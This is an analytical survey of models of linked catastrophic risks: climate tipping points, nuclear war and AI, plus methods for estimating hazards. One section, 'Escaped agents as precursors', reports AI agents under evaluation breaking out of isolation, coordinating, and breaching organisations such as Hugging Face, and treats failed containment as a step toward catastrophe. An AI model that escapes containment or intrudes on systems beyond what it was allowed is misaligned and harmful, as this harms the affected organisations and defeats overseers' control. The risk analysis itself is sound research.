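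Other economists had argued that the number of states forces them to keep such models simple. Cai, Judd and Lontzek reply that the "curse of dimensionality" is "not a valid excuse for oversimplified modeling". Their success suggests that a joint model of several catastrophes could be computed, but it would still need inputs. The five tipping events require fifteen numbers for their hazards, timing and damages, and up to twenty more for the links between them. Climate scientists could at least base their estimates of these numbers on physical models and records of past climates.

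The solution is a policy that sets the carbon price in response to events, so the future price is uncertain. In Cai, Judd and Lontzek's benchmark case with uncertain economic growth, the median carbon price in 2100 is equivalent to about $78 per tonne of CO2, with a 10 per cent chance of a price above $190.

### From $15 to $116 a tonne

The social cost of carbon is the total future damage from emitting one more tonne of CO2, discounted to the year of the emission. A higher figure justifies spending more to avoid that tonne. Cai and colleagues get a cost of $15 in 2010 with no tipping events and Nordhaus's usual assumptions, and $116 with five linked tipping events and different assumptions about the planner's preferences.

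At the lower figure, the planner cuts emissions by about 18 per cent in 2010, and warming approaches 3°C by 2100. At the higher figure, the planner cuts emissions by 56 per cent immediately and ends them by 2050, which holds warming to about 1.4°C. Moving from the lower figure to the higher one reduces the chance that at least one tipping event begins from 46 to 11 per cent by 2100, and from 91 to 29 per cent by 2200.

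Much of the increase in the carbon price comes from how the model represents the planner's preferences rather than from tipping points. DICE uses one number, the η of the previous section, for both how much the planner dislikes risk and how much the planner dislikes inequality between generations. If people in 2100 will be richer, a planner who strongly dislikes inequality has less reason to make sacrifices for them now. Cai and colleagues separate the two attitudes with a method by the economists Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin. They set risk aversion at 3.066 and the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures willingness to accept unequal consumption over time, at 1.5. In DICE these are 1.45 and 1/1.45, or about 0.69.

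The choice of elasticity has a large effect on discounting. Suppose there is no uncertainty, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and the planner discounts welfare by 1.5 per cent a year. A loss of consumption a century from now then counts for about 1.3 per cent as much as the same loss today with the DICE elasticity, and about 6 per cent as much with an elasticity of 1.5. The table below shows how the carbon price varies with this and other assumptions.

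| Tipping events | Risk aversion | Elasticity | Cost per tonne of CO2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.45 | 0.69 | $15 |
| None | 3.066 | 1.5 | $36 |
| Five, linked | 1.45 | 0.69 | $28 |
| Five, linked | 0.67 | 1.5 | $104 |
| Five, linked | 3.066 | 1.5 | $116 |
| Five, linked | 10 | 1.5 | $146 |
| Five, linked | 3.066 | 2 | $151 |
| Five, not linked | 3.066 | 1.5 | $109 |
| Five, linked, with other damages and timing | 3.066 | 1.5 | $50–166 |

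Tipping events raise the price by a factor of 1.9 under the standard preferences and by a factor of 3.2, from $36 to $116, under the new ones, because a planner who cares more about the distant future also cares more about slow, permanent damage. Most of the change comes from the elasticity. Changing it to 1.5 raises the price from $28 to $104, even though risk aversion falls from 1.45 to 0.67. Then raising risk aversion to 3.066 adds only $12.

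Cai and colleagues nevertheless write that the decision to avert climate tipping points depends crucially on relatively high risk aversion, and that their findings agree with Martin and Pindyck's. Their own figures support this dependence only weakly, at least until risk aversion approaches 10. In Martin and Pindyck's model, a higher η makes catastrophes worth more to prevent. In DICE, it also makes the planner less willing to pay to benefit a richer future generation, so the two effects oppose each other. A modeller who uses a single number for attitudes to both risk and future wealth cannot tell which one produced the result.

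The price also depends on the damages and how quickly they arrive, and varying both gives the range from $50 to $166. The lowest figure is more than three times the original $15 but less than half of $116. If the transition times vary within the model instead of being fixed in advance, the price is $94.

The recommended policy is less reliable than the carbon price. DICE allows an economy to halve its emissions overnight, even though real economies have coal-fired power stations with decades of use left in them. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that DICE makes emission cuts fairly cheap and has the oceans absorb too much carbon. They also use a single value for how strongly the climate responds to CO2, so the planner is uncertain about tipping events but not about the warming that causes them.

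### What the links change

Removing all the links between tipping events lowers the initial price only from $116 to $109. Using more pessimistic expert opinions about the links raises it only to $121. A planner deciding how much to cut emissions in 2010 could therefore have ignored the links with little effect on the decision.

The links matter much more after an event has begun. Without them, each event lowers the carbon price, because the planner can no longer prevent it and has less left to protect. With them, the price can go up or down, as in one simulated future that Cai and colleagues follow:

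- Greenland begins to melt. The price rises sharply, because an Atlantic collapse, the most damaging event, has become more likely.
- The Atlantic circulation collapses, and the price falls a long way.
- El Niño becomes more persistent. The price rises slightly, because this makes the loss of the Amazon more likely.
- The Amazon dies back, and the price halves. Only West Antarctica is left to protect.

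The best policy also depends on which system tips first. If the Greenland ice sheet tips first, the best policy ends emissions before 2040. If the Atlantic circulation tips first, the carbon price follows its lowest path, but it stays above $110 and the planner still prevents more than 60 per cent of emissions. Tipping of the West Antarctic ice sheet makes little difference to the policy. Some researchers think parts of that sheet are already in irreversible retreat, and Cai and colleagues conclude that even if the whole sheet has tipped, this should not much weaken the case for cutting emissions.

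In the invented world with nuclear, climate and AI risks, too, ignoring the links does very little harm in the first state but much more once AI has become advanced. An analyst who tests only whether the links change today's best action could wrongly conclude that they don't matter.

All five climate hazards rise with temperature, so the planner can reduce them all with the same action, and the links between them affect only how much of it to take. No single action reduces the risks from nuclear war, climate change and AI together, so a planner who faces all three has to choose between them, and a modest change in the links may reverse the choice. The model's tipping events also make the world poorer but kill no one, so it has no state for the end of civilisation.

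### A rival model with three tipping points

In the conference draft *Tipping the Climate Dominoes*, Lemoine and Traeger (2014) reached a much less dramatic answer. They also start from DICE but add three broader changes. The first raises the long-run warming caused by a doubling of CO2 from 3°C to 5°C, the second halves the rate at which CO2 leaves the atmosphere, and the third makes damage grow with the cube of the temperature instead of its square. These changes affect one another only indirectly. For example, slower removal of CO2 causes more warming, which makes the other two changes more likely.

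Each of the three changes either has or has not happened, so there are eight possible combinations. Lemoine and Traeger first solve for the world in which all three have happened and then work backwards, as in the invented example.

In the draft, accounting for the three tipping points raises the best carbon tax in 2015 from $5.70 to $11 per tonne of CO2 and lowers peak warming from nearly 4°C to just under 3°C. The published version, *Economics of tipping the climate dominoes* (2016), also reports that the tax nearly doubles and peak warming falls by about 1°C. Two years before the draft, Lemoine and Traeger's *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (2012) found that possible tipping points raised the tax by at most 45 per cent in its main cases.

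Cai and colleagues criticise the three-part model for defining its tipping points loosely, setting their probabilities arbitrarily and letting them change the climate instantly. They attribute the gap between the two models' results to these choices and the planner's preferences. Judging by their own table, preferences appear to account for most of it. With the usual DICE preferences, their five tipping events raise the carbon price from $15 to $28, a factor of 1.9, and Lemoine and Traeger's tax rises by the same factor. The match may be partly luck, because the two models start from different prices and use different versions of DICE, but more detailed tipping points do not by themselves produce an eightfold increase.

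The models also differ in how warming triggers tipping points. In Cai and colleagues' model, the hazard depends on how warm the planet is. If it warmed to 2°C and stayed there, the chance that at least one tipping event began over the next century would be about 44 per cent. In Lemoine and Traeger's model, each tipping point has a fixed but unknown threshold temperature, which could be anywhere up to 7.8°C. Any temperature already reached without triggering a tipping point must be safe, so a planet that stays at 2°C faces no further risk. Warming from 2°C to 2.5°C would carry about a 24 per cent chance of crossing at least one of three remaining thresholds.

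Cai and colleagues model what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call a state risk, which makes it worth cooling an overheated planet again, whereas Lemoine and Traeger model a transition risk, for which it is enough to stop the warming.

Lemoine and Traeger's draft is ambiguous about how much interactions matter. Together, the three tipping points raise the 2015 tax by only 5 per cent more than the sum of their separate effects, and in the abstract Lemoine and Traeger take this as a sign that interactions are not crucial. But in the main text they explain that without interactions the combined effect should be smaller than the sum, because a tax that helps to avoid one tipping point also helps to avoid the others. A combined effect close to the sum therefore implies interactions strong enough to offset this overlap. By 2050 the combined effect is 30 per cent larger than the sum.

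The draft also indicates the value of noticing a tipping event. If governments follow a moderate climate policy and switch to the best one as soon as the climate crosses the first threshold, the cost compared with acting now is $2.7 trillion. If they react only to the second threshold, the cost is $3.9 trillion.

Two more recent papers extend these models but do not revise the estimates of how tipping events affect one another. *A Machine Learning Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Stochastic Control Problems in Economics* (2024) applies a new solution method to DSICE. *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (2025) replaces the single planner with regions that can join or leave a coalition, but it includes only one tipping event.

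### Extinction risks that compete

The published work closest to a joint model of nuclear war, climate change and AI may be a calculation that Ismam, who has a background in insurance, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. It uses a continuous-time Markov chain, in which events can happen at any moment and each has a rate instead of a probability per decade. Insurers use such chains to model people moving between health, sickness and death. In Ismam's chain, humanity starts in one live state and can move to any of eleven absorbing states, each a different existential catastrophe.

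The inputs come from *The Precipice*, in which the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. For demonstration only, Ismam adds assumptions about how each rate changes over time, including that the nuclear rate peaks mid-century and the climate rate doubles every ten years.

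The total risk over the century is 17.8 per cent. Nuclear war and climate change have the same probability in isolation, but nuclear war is slightly more likely to end the world, with a chance of 0.095 per cent against 0.088, because the climate rate is highest late in the century, when another catastrophe may already have ended it. Eliminating nuclear war would reduce the total by only 0.082 percentage points, because one of the other risks could still end the world instead.

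The expected time until a catastrophe is 194 years, but this depends heavily on an arbitrary assumption about how fast the AI rate rises. Ismam's table has the rate doubling every five years, but the published figures match a doubling every ten years. With a five-year doubling and the same 10 per cent risk over the century, the expected time would be about 148 years. It is shorter because Ismam keeps the AI rate constant after the first century, and a faster rise means the rate stays constant at a higher level.

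One reader objected that Ord's estimates include uncertainty about the rates, which a chain with known rates ignores. If the risk is either zero or 20 per cent a century, with equal probability, the chance of catastrophe in the first century is 10 per cent. Surviving that century is some evidence that the risk is zero, so later centuries look safer. The chance of lasting all ten centuries from the start is therefore about 55 per cent, compared with 35 per cent if the risk is known to be 10 per cent a century.

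In this chain, the catastrophes interact only because the first to occur prevents the rest. Ismam suggests adding "elevated states", such as 3°C of warming, that would raise the rate of nuclear war without ending the world. This would link warming to nuclear war, but the chain would still have no actions, so it could not be used to compare policies.

### Collapse, recovery and the chance of another try

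All of Ismam's catastrophes are final, whereas *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* describes three Markov chains in which civilisation can collapse and recover. Their states are extinction, a struggle for survival, preindustrial society, industrial society, a "time of perils" with weapons that could destroy civilisation, settlement of several planets, and settlement of other stars, which counts as permanent safety. The chains include no decisions, and the post that introduces them gives no fitted probabilities.

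In the simplest chain, every civilisation has the same prospects as earlier ones at the same stage. In an invented example, a civilisation in the time of perils has a 60 per cent chance of reaching safety, a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 30 per cent chance of collapse. After a collapse, it has a 90 per cent chance of returning to the time of perils. Its chance V of eventually reaching safety satisfies V = 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 × V, so V is 82 per cent. Immediately after a collapse, the chance is 74 per cent. A collapse therefore reduces the chance of reaching safety by one-tenth as much as extinction does, and this fraction equals the chance of never recovering.

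The second chain uses state augmentation again, adding the number of previous collapses to the state, because each civilisation may use up fuel, phosphorus and other resources that the next one will need. If every civilisation after the first has only a 30 per cent chance of reaching safety and a 60 per cent chance of another collapse, the initial chance of success falls to 78 per cent, and after one collapse it is 59 per cent. A collapse now reduces the chance of success by about a quarter as much as extinction does.

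This affects which catastrophes look worst. If resources limit the number of attempts, a nuclear war that destroys resources may do more lasting harm than a pandemic that leaves them intact, and saving resources for later civilisations may be more useful than speeding up recovery. If humanity could have hundreds of attempts, long-lasting pollution that slightly reduced the chance of success in each would matter more.

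The third chain divides the time of perils into years of progress, so even a recession can do long-term harm in the model. If the chance of collapse is 0.2 per cent a year, a depression that delays progress by ten years adds about a 2 per cent chance of collapse. If a collapse reduces the chance of eventual success by 20 per cent, the depression lowers the future's expected value by 0.4 per cent. The post gives this as a rough illustration. According to the post, the chains also treat AI crudely and cannot easily represent outcomes that depend on something other than technological progress, such as a lasting global dictatorship.

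*Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* left numerical estimates to a later stage, and *Two tools for rethinking existential risk* introduces calculators that let users enter their own. This makes it easier to see where people disagree, but the results are only as reliable as each user's guess about how many times a civilisation can rebuild.

Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulate collapse and recovery over 1,000 yearly steps in ten scenarios that differ in form of government, resources and resilience. A civilisation collapses when it exhausts its resources or suffers a random shock, then lies dormant before growing again. It is technologically active for between 38 and 100 per cent of its lifespan, depending on the scenario. Universe Today's *Which Types of Civilizations Collapse and Which Can Endure?* reports that two scenarios, the Golden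 Age and Out of Eden, grow without interruption, while Big Brother and Sword of Damocles collapse early and often. The simulation can show the effect of changing a scenario's resilience, but it does not search for the best policy. The differences between societies stem from the assumptions that define the scenarios.

Sepulveda-Jimenez examines how much such assumptions matter in a preprint that estimates the probability of civilisation suffering an unrecoverable collapse within 1,000 years. It compares three model structures: a temporary time of perils, a Markov chain of competing risks, and a model in which the hazard depends on how technology and governance develop. Forecasts of extinction by 2100 from a large tournament help to set the rates. The median estimate ranges from about 1 to about 49 per cent, and nearly all of that spread comes from the choice of structure.

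### Choosing between extinction and suffering

One unfinished model from an online discussion does include decisions. It is an MDP for a person who can work on preventing extinction, on preventing astronomical suffering (suffering on a scale far beyond anything in history), or on neither. Extinction and astronomical suffering are both absorbing states, and the third state is a world that has avoided them so far. The probabilities are fictitious multiples of a small number c:

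| Work on | Extinction, each step | Suffering, each step | Chance that suffering is the final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20c | c | 4.8% |
| Extinction | 10c | c | 9.1% |
| Suffering | 20c | 0.5c | 2.4% |

The last column follows from the other two because the world must eventually enter one of the absorbing states. Work on preventing extinction doesn't change the chance of astronomical suffering in each step, but it nearly doubles the eventual chance because the world survives longer. The model's creators infer that if astronomical suffering is bad enough, preventing extinction could do more harm than good. They did not solve for the value of each policy.

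Suppose c is 0.5 per cent a decade and the discount factor is 0.75. An ordinary decade is worth 1, extinction is worth 0, and a decade of astronomical suffering is worth −M. Work on preventing extinction is the best choice if M is below about 13, and work on preventing suffering is better if M is above that. If M exceeds about 67, preventing extinction is worse than doing nothing, because the expected value of continued survival is negative.

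These thresholds depend on the assumption that each kind of work affects only one danger. The discussion lists AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, as work that could reduce both. Adding alignment as a fourth action could make the choice between the other two kinds of work irrelevant. The model also fixes one action for all time, but allowing the action to change would not improve the best result, because there is only one live state and the probabilities are constant.

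### Shocks that arrive together

*Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks* starts from five written scenarios for 2075: climate disaster, world war, runaway AI, an escaped product of synthetic biology, and a long boom that ends in collapse. It translates them into curves for 19 indicators, such as GDP growth and trade, and then combines the shocks. This is a different kind of model, with no transition probabilities and no planner.

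After a single catastrophe, even a very severe one, the modelled economy recovers within 25 years. If several strike close together around the middle of the period, it may not recover within 25 years. If the catastrophes also interact modestly, three to five of them put humanity on what the paper calls a path towards extinction.

The evidence for that last result is weak. The model does not include deaths, so extinction is an interpretation of economic decline. A severe shock means a 50 per cent change in a growth rate, which usually slows growth rather than shrinking the economy. Halving a growth rate of 3 per cent three times would still leave growth of nearly 0.4 per cent, so a steep decline requires a further assumption, such as the interaction effect. The paper illustrates how a cascade could overwhelm recovery, but it does not estimate how strong the interactions are or how likely the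 shocks are to coincide.

### A network of fifty risks

In *Failure dynamics of the global risk network*, Szymanski, Lin and colleagues (2013) estimated interactions between risks from data. They used a World Economic Forum report in which more than 1,000 experts rated the likelihood of 50 global risks over the next decade and named the pairs that most influence each other, which gave 515 links. They then searched news reports, academic articles and Wikipedia to decide which risks were active in each month from 2000 to 2012.

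Their model resembles house fires in a city. Some houses catch fire on their own and others catch fire from their neighbours. The chance that an inactive risk becomes active in a given month is

1 − e^(−(its own rate + the rates from all active neighbours)).

The model has only three fitted parameters, although its fifty yes-or-no risks have about a million billion possible combinations. One parameter controls how readily risks start by themselves, another how readily they spread, and the third how long they last. The experts' ratings determine how the individual risks differ.

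The version with links fits the history better than the version without them, at the 1 per cent significance level. It also has more risks active in an average month, 13.8 against 10.75. This difference understates the links' effect in the model, because the researchers fitted each version separately. Risks in the linked version start by themselves at only 40 per cent of the rate in the other version, so removing only the links would leave fewer than 10.75 active.

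Some risks, such as cyber attacks, start often but spread little. Severe income inequality is the most likely both to start and to spread. In simulations it is active 90 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for rising greenhouse gas emissions. A chain of crises that begins with water shortages has more than a 1 per cent chance of lasting over eight centuries, even if no risk starts by itself again.

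Szymanski and colleagues suggest specialists could use the results to decide which harmful risks to separate from the network or make less likely, but the model has no costs or actions, and they do not optimise anything. The model gives each pair of risks a single two-way link, so it could not represent the opposite effects that Greenland and the Atlantic circulation have on each other. It also could not represent a risk that makes another less likely.

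The paper concludes that the experts' ratings were excellent estimates of the chance of each risk over ten years. That overstates the evidence, because the ratings come from a report published in 2013 and the history ends in 2012, so the experts already knew which crises had occurred.

The method also needs a history to fit. Most of the fifty risks are chronic problems or crises that come and go, so thirteen years of monthly data contain many examples of them starting, spreading and ending. The list includes the spread of weapons of mass destruction, but not nuclear war or AI. A nuclear war between major powers and an AI catastrophe would be inactive in all 156 months, so the data could not show how often either starts or what makes it more likely.

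## Evidence on how likely each catastrophe is

Modellers have no history of repeated nuclear wars or AI catastrophes to fit. Yet for each risk, the planner needs the hazard in every state of the world, the severity of the catastrophe, and the effect and cost of every action. In the invented world with four live states, the planner needs four hazards for nuclear war alone, and estimating how they change with the climate and AI is a separate problem of evidence. The inputs come from historical records, structured risk analysis and expert opinion.

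### Eighty-one years without a nuclear war

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If nuclear wars start at a constant rate of λ a year, the chance of 81 years without one is e^(−81λ). That chance drops below 5 per cent when λ is above 3.7 per cent, so the record is hard to reconcile with higher rates but compatible with any lower rate, including zero.

To get a single estimate, an analyst also needs a prior, which is a probability distribution for λ chosen before seeing the record. With the commonly used Jeffreys prior, the expected rate is 0.5/81, or about 0.6 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.0006 to 3.1 per cent. The chance of a nuclear war in the next decade is then 5.7 per cent, with an interval from 0.006 to 27 per cent. A prior that treats all rates as equally likely doubles the expected rate and makes the lower end of the interval about fifty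 times as high. The record limits the upper end of the interval, but the lower end comes almost entirely from the prior. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) points out that the prior matters unusually much for existential risks because so little evidence is available to correct it.

The calculation also assumes that the rate stayed constant even though arsenals, warning systems and the number of nuclear states changed. It ignores that only survivors can look back at the record, an effect that Beard and colleagues call the anthropic shadow. It also covers every nuclear war, however small. If only a tenth of such wars would be global catastrophes, the hazard for the model is about 0.6 per cent a decade, but that fraction is also an assumption, not a count.

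### What near misses add

Near misses seem to offer a way to estimate the risk of war when there are few wars to count. Beard and colleagues illustrate Gordon Woo's argument with the example of an asteroid strike that has a 0.4 per cent chance of happening each year. A century of records would probably contain no strike, and an analyst who counted only strikes would then underestimate the risk. Including asteroids that passed close by would improve the estimate, because astronomers know how the number of near passes relates to the number of hits.

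Nobody knows the corresponding ratio for nuclear war. *Reflections on the Risk Analysis of Nuclear War* (Baum, 2018) describes a list of 60 incidents that Baum and his colleagues compiled, made up of the Second World War and 59 events that went part of the way to nuclear war. That is about 0.8 incidents a year over the 73 years before they published it. Because none of the 59 became a nuclear war, the same 5 per cent test puts the chance that an incident does so below about 5 per cent. Multiplying the two figures gives an upper limit of 4 per cent a year. The 73 years without a nuclear war give the same limit without the list, because a longer list raises the rate of incidents but lowers the limit on the chance per incident in the same proportion.

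The list changes the estimate only if there is separate evidence of how close each incident came to nuclear war, and analysts disagree about that. Baum cites Lewis and colleagues, who think several came pretty close, and Tertrais, who does not. Lundgren estimates a 61 per cent chance of nuclear war over the whole Cold War. That estimate uses a 21.3 per cent chance that the Cuban missile crisis would end in nuclear war, based on the personal estimates of President Kennedy and his national security adviser. Baum notes that many of the other inputs are Lundgren's own judgements and that none has a range.

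### Breaking a nuclear war into steps

Another approach is to estimate how likely each step toward a war is and multiply the estimates. In a 1985 study that Baum reviews, Marsh found about one American false alarm a year. Some launch rules would require both radar and satellites to report an attack within the 27-minute flight of a Soviet land-based missile. Since 27 minutes is 0.000051 of a year, two unrelated false alarms would coincide about once in 20,000 years.

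This estimate assumes that the alarms are unrelated. If one alarm in a hundred had a cause that affected both systems, such as a mistake in shared software, double alarms would occur about once a century, some 200 times as often as if the alarms were unrelated. In *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, Paté-Cornell (2025) gives this kind of dependence as a main reason to use numbers. She argues that describing risks in words such as "small" or "bigger than" usually overlooks such connections and gives no rational way to compare risks.

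Paté-Cornell's method lets an analyst use Bayes' rule to combine test results, experience with similar equipment, models, near misses and expert opinion, so it does not require statistics on the catastrophe itself. The designers of the first nuclear power stations, for instance, drew on experience with submarine reactors. Her three worked examples, anaesthesia, a spacecraft's heat shield and cyberattacks, all have parts that somebody can test or observe. A model of nuclear war has some parts like that, such as radar, but it also needs the probability that a president orders a launch.

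Published estimates of the probability of nuclear war remain uncertain. Hellman multiplied the rate of events that could start a crisis like the Cuban one by the chances of each further escalation. He also proposed starting from rates that are clearly too high (1 per cent a day) and too low (one in a million a year), then repeatedly moving them closer together by factors of ten until neither can easily be ruled out. Barrett and colleagues modelled how false alarms could lead Russia or the United States to launch, under two sets of assumptions. The table compares Hellman's and Barrett's results with the Jeffreys estimate.

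| Event | Method | Rate per year | Chance per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any nuclear war | 81 years without one | 0.0006–3.1% | 0.006–27% |
| Russian-American war from a Cuba-like crisis | Hellman, chain of events | 0.02–0.5% | 0.2–5% |
| Russian-American war from a false alarm | Barrett and colleagues, first assumptions | 0.02–7% | 0.2–50% |
| Russian-American war from a false alarm | Barrett and colleagues, second assumptions | 0.001–5% | 0.01–39% |
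| Any nuclear war | Hellman, orders of magnitude | About 1% | About 10% |

Combining the methods can narrow these ranges. If the chance of a false alarm causing a war had been 7 per cent a year since 1945, the chance of no such war by now would be about 0.3 per cent. The top of Barrett and colleagues' range is therefore hard to believe unless the danger has grown.

### The National Academies' review

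Hellman called for scientific bodies to estimate how often nuclear deterrence might fail. According to a Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory publication, his proposal led to a study ordered by the U.S. Congress, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023). The study's committee reviewed methods but did not estimate the risk.

It found little direct evidence about the probability of nuclear war, and concluded that analysts often have only expert opinion to rely on. Because of this uncertainty, it called the policy relevance of an overall risk analysis "unclear". It was more positive about analyzing narrow questions, such as whether a border detector will register a given level of radiation. Its second report found many US government analyses of such questions but few of the overall risk of nuclear war.

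The National Academies also suggest that relative risks may be more useful to a decision maker than absolute ones. This is often true for a single danger: a general choosing between two warning systems needs to know which is safer, not how likely war is. But a planner who can halve either the nuclear hazard or the AI hazard has to know which is larger, and the committee notes that a relative risk generally has to be calculated from an absolute one. A joint model therefore needs overall risk estimates, which the committee trusted least.

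More analysis can increase the uncertainty. If an analyst discovers a new way for a system to fail, the range of plausible risks should widen.

### Asking experts

Beard and colleagues examined 67 quantified claims about 13 hazards. They found that 45 per cent of their sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or a formal argument. They then rated ten methods, seven of which appear here, on four criteria.

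| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Structured elicitation | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
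| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The ratings are the three researchers' informal judgements. No method rates best on every criterion, and the better ones tend to need more skill and money. Studies that use the same method can still disagree. Two studies of laboratory research on influenza used the same simple model, but their estimates of the probability of a pandemic differed by a factor of more than ten million because they used different inputs.

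Beard and colleagues particularly recommend structured elicitation, which is meant to improve experts' judgements before they are combined. In the Delphi technique, experts answer a question, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and answer again, usually over two or more rounds. A newer procedure, IDEA, lets experts argue directly and then submit final estimates in private. Both can still go wrong if the organisers choose people who share a bias, or if participants defer to the group.

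The wording of a question also affects how experts answer it. When David Manheim asked infectious disease specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people, many rejected the idea. He then asked what fundamental reason would prevent it and what properties such a disease would need. Most gave usable answers that agreed reasonably well. One still said it was impossible, but now argued that public health measures would always stop it.

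Organisers can also give more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. This works in several fields, but there are no past human extinctions on which to test forecasters. Skill at short-term forecasting may not carry over to these risks either, since even the best performers in a large forecasting project did much worse on events more than a year away.

In a model built from separate steps, multiplying experts' median answers can also misstate their median estimate of the overall risk. Suppose that three experts put the chance of superintelligence at 90, 50 and 10 per cent, and the chance that it would cause extinction at 10, 2 and 90 per cent respectively. Multiplying the two medians gives 5 per cent, but the experts' individual answers imply overall risks of 9, 1 and 9 per cent, with a median of 9. To reflect their views, a modeller has to keep each expert's answers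 together.

Baum (2020) adds in his reply, *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, that a probability means little without the severity of the event, and that analyses should be designed around decisions. The severity of nuclear war is disputed. Hundreds of millions could die directly and billions indirectly, but the indirect deaths depend on how much smoke reaches the upper atmosphere and what happens to harvests and trade. According to Baum's review, one widely used figure of two billion is the number of people at risk of starvation after a war between India and Pakistan, not a prediction of how many would die.

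### RAND's six risks

The summary of the RAND assessment by Willis and colleagues describes the quality of the evidence in words. The assessment does not put all six risks on one numerical scale, and it includes a section titled "Why We Do Not Focus on Probabilities".

| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet with global effects | Once in about 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observations |
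| Supervolcano | Once in about 15,000 years | Clear that eruptions occur, limited on when, where and global effects |
| Severe pandemic | No single figure | Strong that natural pandemics will increase, little on accidents or engineered diseases |
| Climate change | 2°C likely, above 4°C less than 1% | Robust for temperatures soon, weaker for later decades and tipping points |
| Nuclear war | Negligible to above 80% this century | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
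| AI | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

The most precise figures are for natural hazards, whose rates do not depend on human decisions. People can change the other risks quickly, which makes them harder to estimate but also means a planner can act on them. Assuming a constant rate, the estimates for nuclear war are equivalent to between almost zero and 15 per cent a decade.

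Climate science provides much better models than the other two fields, but the modeller still has to decide what counts as a transition. Willis and colleagues regard 2°C of warming as catastrophic in some places but not globally, and warming above 4°C as potentially catastrophic. The world will probably enter a model's "damaged climate" state if that state begins at 2°C, but the chance is below 1 per cent if it begins at 4°C. The invented example's 30 per cent a decade is therefore meaningless until the modeller chooses a threshold. Beard and colleagues add that most climate models were not built to study catastrophes, so researchers disagree about whether the models' most extreme results are warnings or modelling faults.

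### Turning an AI forecast into a transition probability

AI forecasts usually give a date, while a Markov decision process needs a probability for each step. If the median date is *m* years away and the rate is constant, the chance of arrival within a decade is

P = 1 − 2^(−10/m).

In July 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus listed August 2028 as the expected date for "weakly general AI", about two years away, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", about six years away. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gave a median of 2050 among its experts, 24 years away. Assuming a constant yearly chance of arrival, a median of two years gives a 97 per cent chance of arrival within a decade, six years gives 69 per cent and 24 years gives 25 per cent.

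These forecasts concern different events. The institute asked about AI that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, a much higher standard than "weakly general". Its median date is conditional on such AI arriving before 2100, which the experts thought 80 per cent likely. The chance of arrival by 2050 is therefore about 40 per cent, not 50, which lowers the probability per decade from 25 to 19 per cent.

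A constant rate describes disagreement between forecasts poorly. Suppose a planner thinks the true median time to arrival is equally likely to be two years or 24 years. The chance of arrival in the first decade is then 61 per cent. If nothing arrives in that decade, the fast forecast was almost certainly wrong, and the chance for the second decade falls to 28 per cent. The model's state therefore has to include the planner's belief about the rate, as it does for other hidden facts.

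In the invented example, limited AI has a 50 per cent chance of becoming advanced each decade. In the version where early safety work permanently halves the AI hazard, safety work is still the best first action if that chance is changed to 97 or 25 per cent. Its advantage over climate protection is 0.083 at 97 per cent and 0.021 at 25 per cent.

None of these forecasts estimates the chance of catastrophe. A modeller might derive a hazard per decade for advanced AI from an estimate for the century, such as Ord's 10 per cent, but the result depends on when advanced AI arrives. If the chance of arrival is 97 per cent a decade, a hazard of about 1.2 per cent in each decade after arrival gives a total of 10 per cent over the century. If the chance of arrival is 25 per cent a decade, the world spends fewer decades with advanced AI on average, so the hazard has to be about 1.7 per cent to give the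 same total. A modeller who takes the arrival date from one group and the risk from another may end up with a combination of assumptions that neither group holds.

### Escaped agents as precursors

AI has caused incidents but no catastrophes. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 had joined the attack. The Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

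A modeller should treat these incidents as precursors, which are evidence about one step towards an AI catastrophe, rather than as catastrophes themselves, because the damage was nowhere near global. In Barrett and Baum's diagram, one of the six conditions for catastrophe is that containment fails. If a modeller raises the probability of that condition from 20 to 60 per cent and the other five probabilities stay the same, the estimated risk triples. This update needs care because the diagram concerns an AI far more intelligent than humans, which the systems in these incidents were not.

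Estimating a rate from the incidents would also require the number of tests in which agents could have broken out but did not. Laboratories may report only some incidents, and they may improve their safeguards afterwards. As with the nuclear near misses, the number of incidents is weak evidence of how often one would end in catastrophe.

### Whether a bad number is worse than none

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that analysts cannot list everything that could go wrong with advanced AI, which is a deeper problem than a lack of data. With a new drug, doctors may not know how likely liver damage is, but they know what it is and how to detect it. When the set of outcomes is unknown, Carpenter and colleagues write, "probabilistic reasoning loses much of its meaning". Past experience does not solve this, because people tend to infer future dangers only from those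 they have already seen.

On this view, a precise figure misleads because it looks like an estimate of the whole risk but covers only the catastrophes that somebody has imagined. Beard and colleagues share part of this worry. They observe that simple models seem most useful when people are overconfident about them, which they call potentially dangerous, and they report that researchers often leave out their uncertainty to protect their credibility. Tonn and Stiefel (2013) had already concluded that none of the existing estimates of extinction risk used a rigorous and suitable method.

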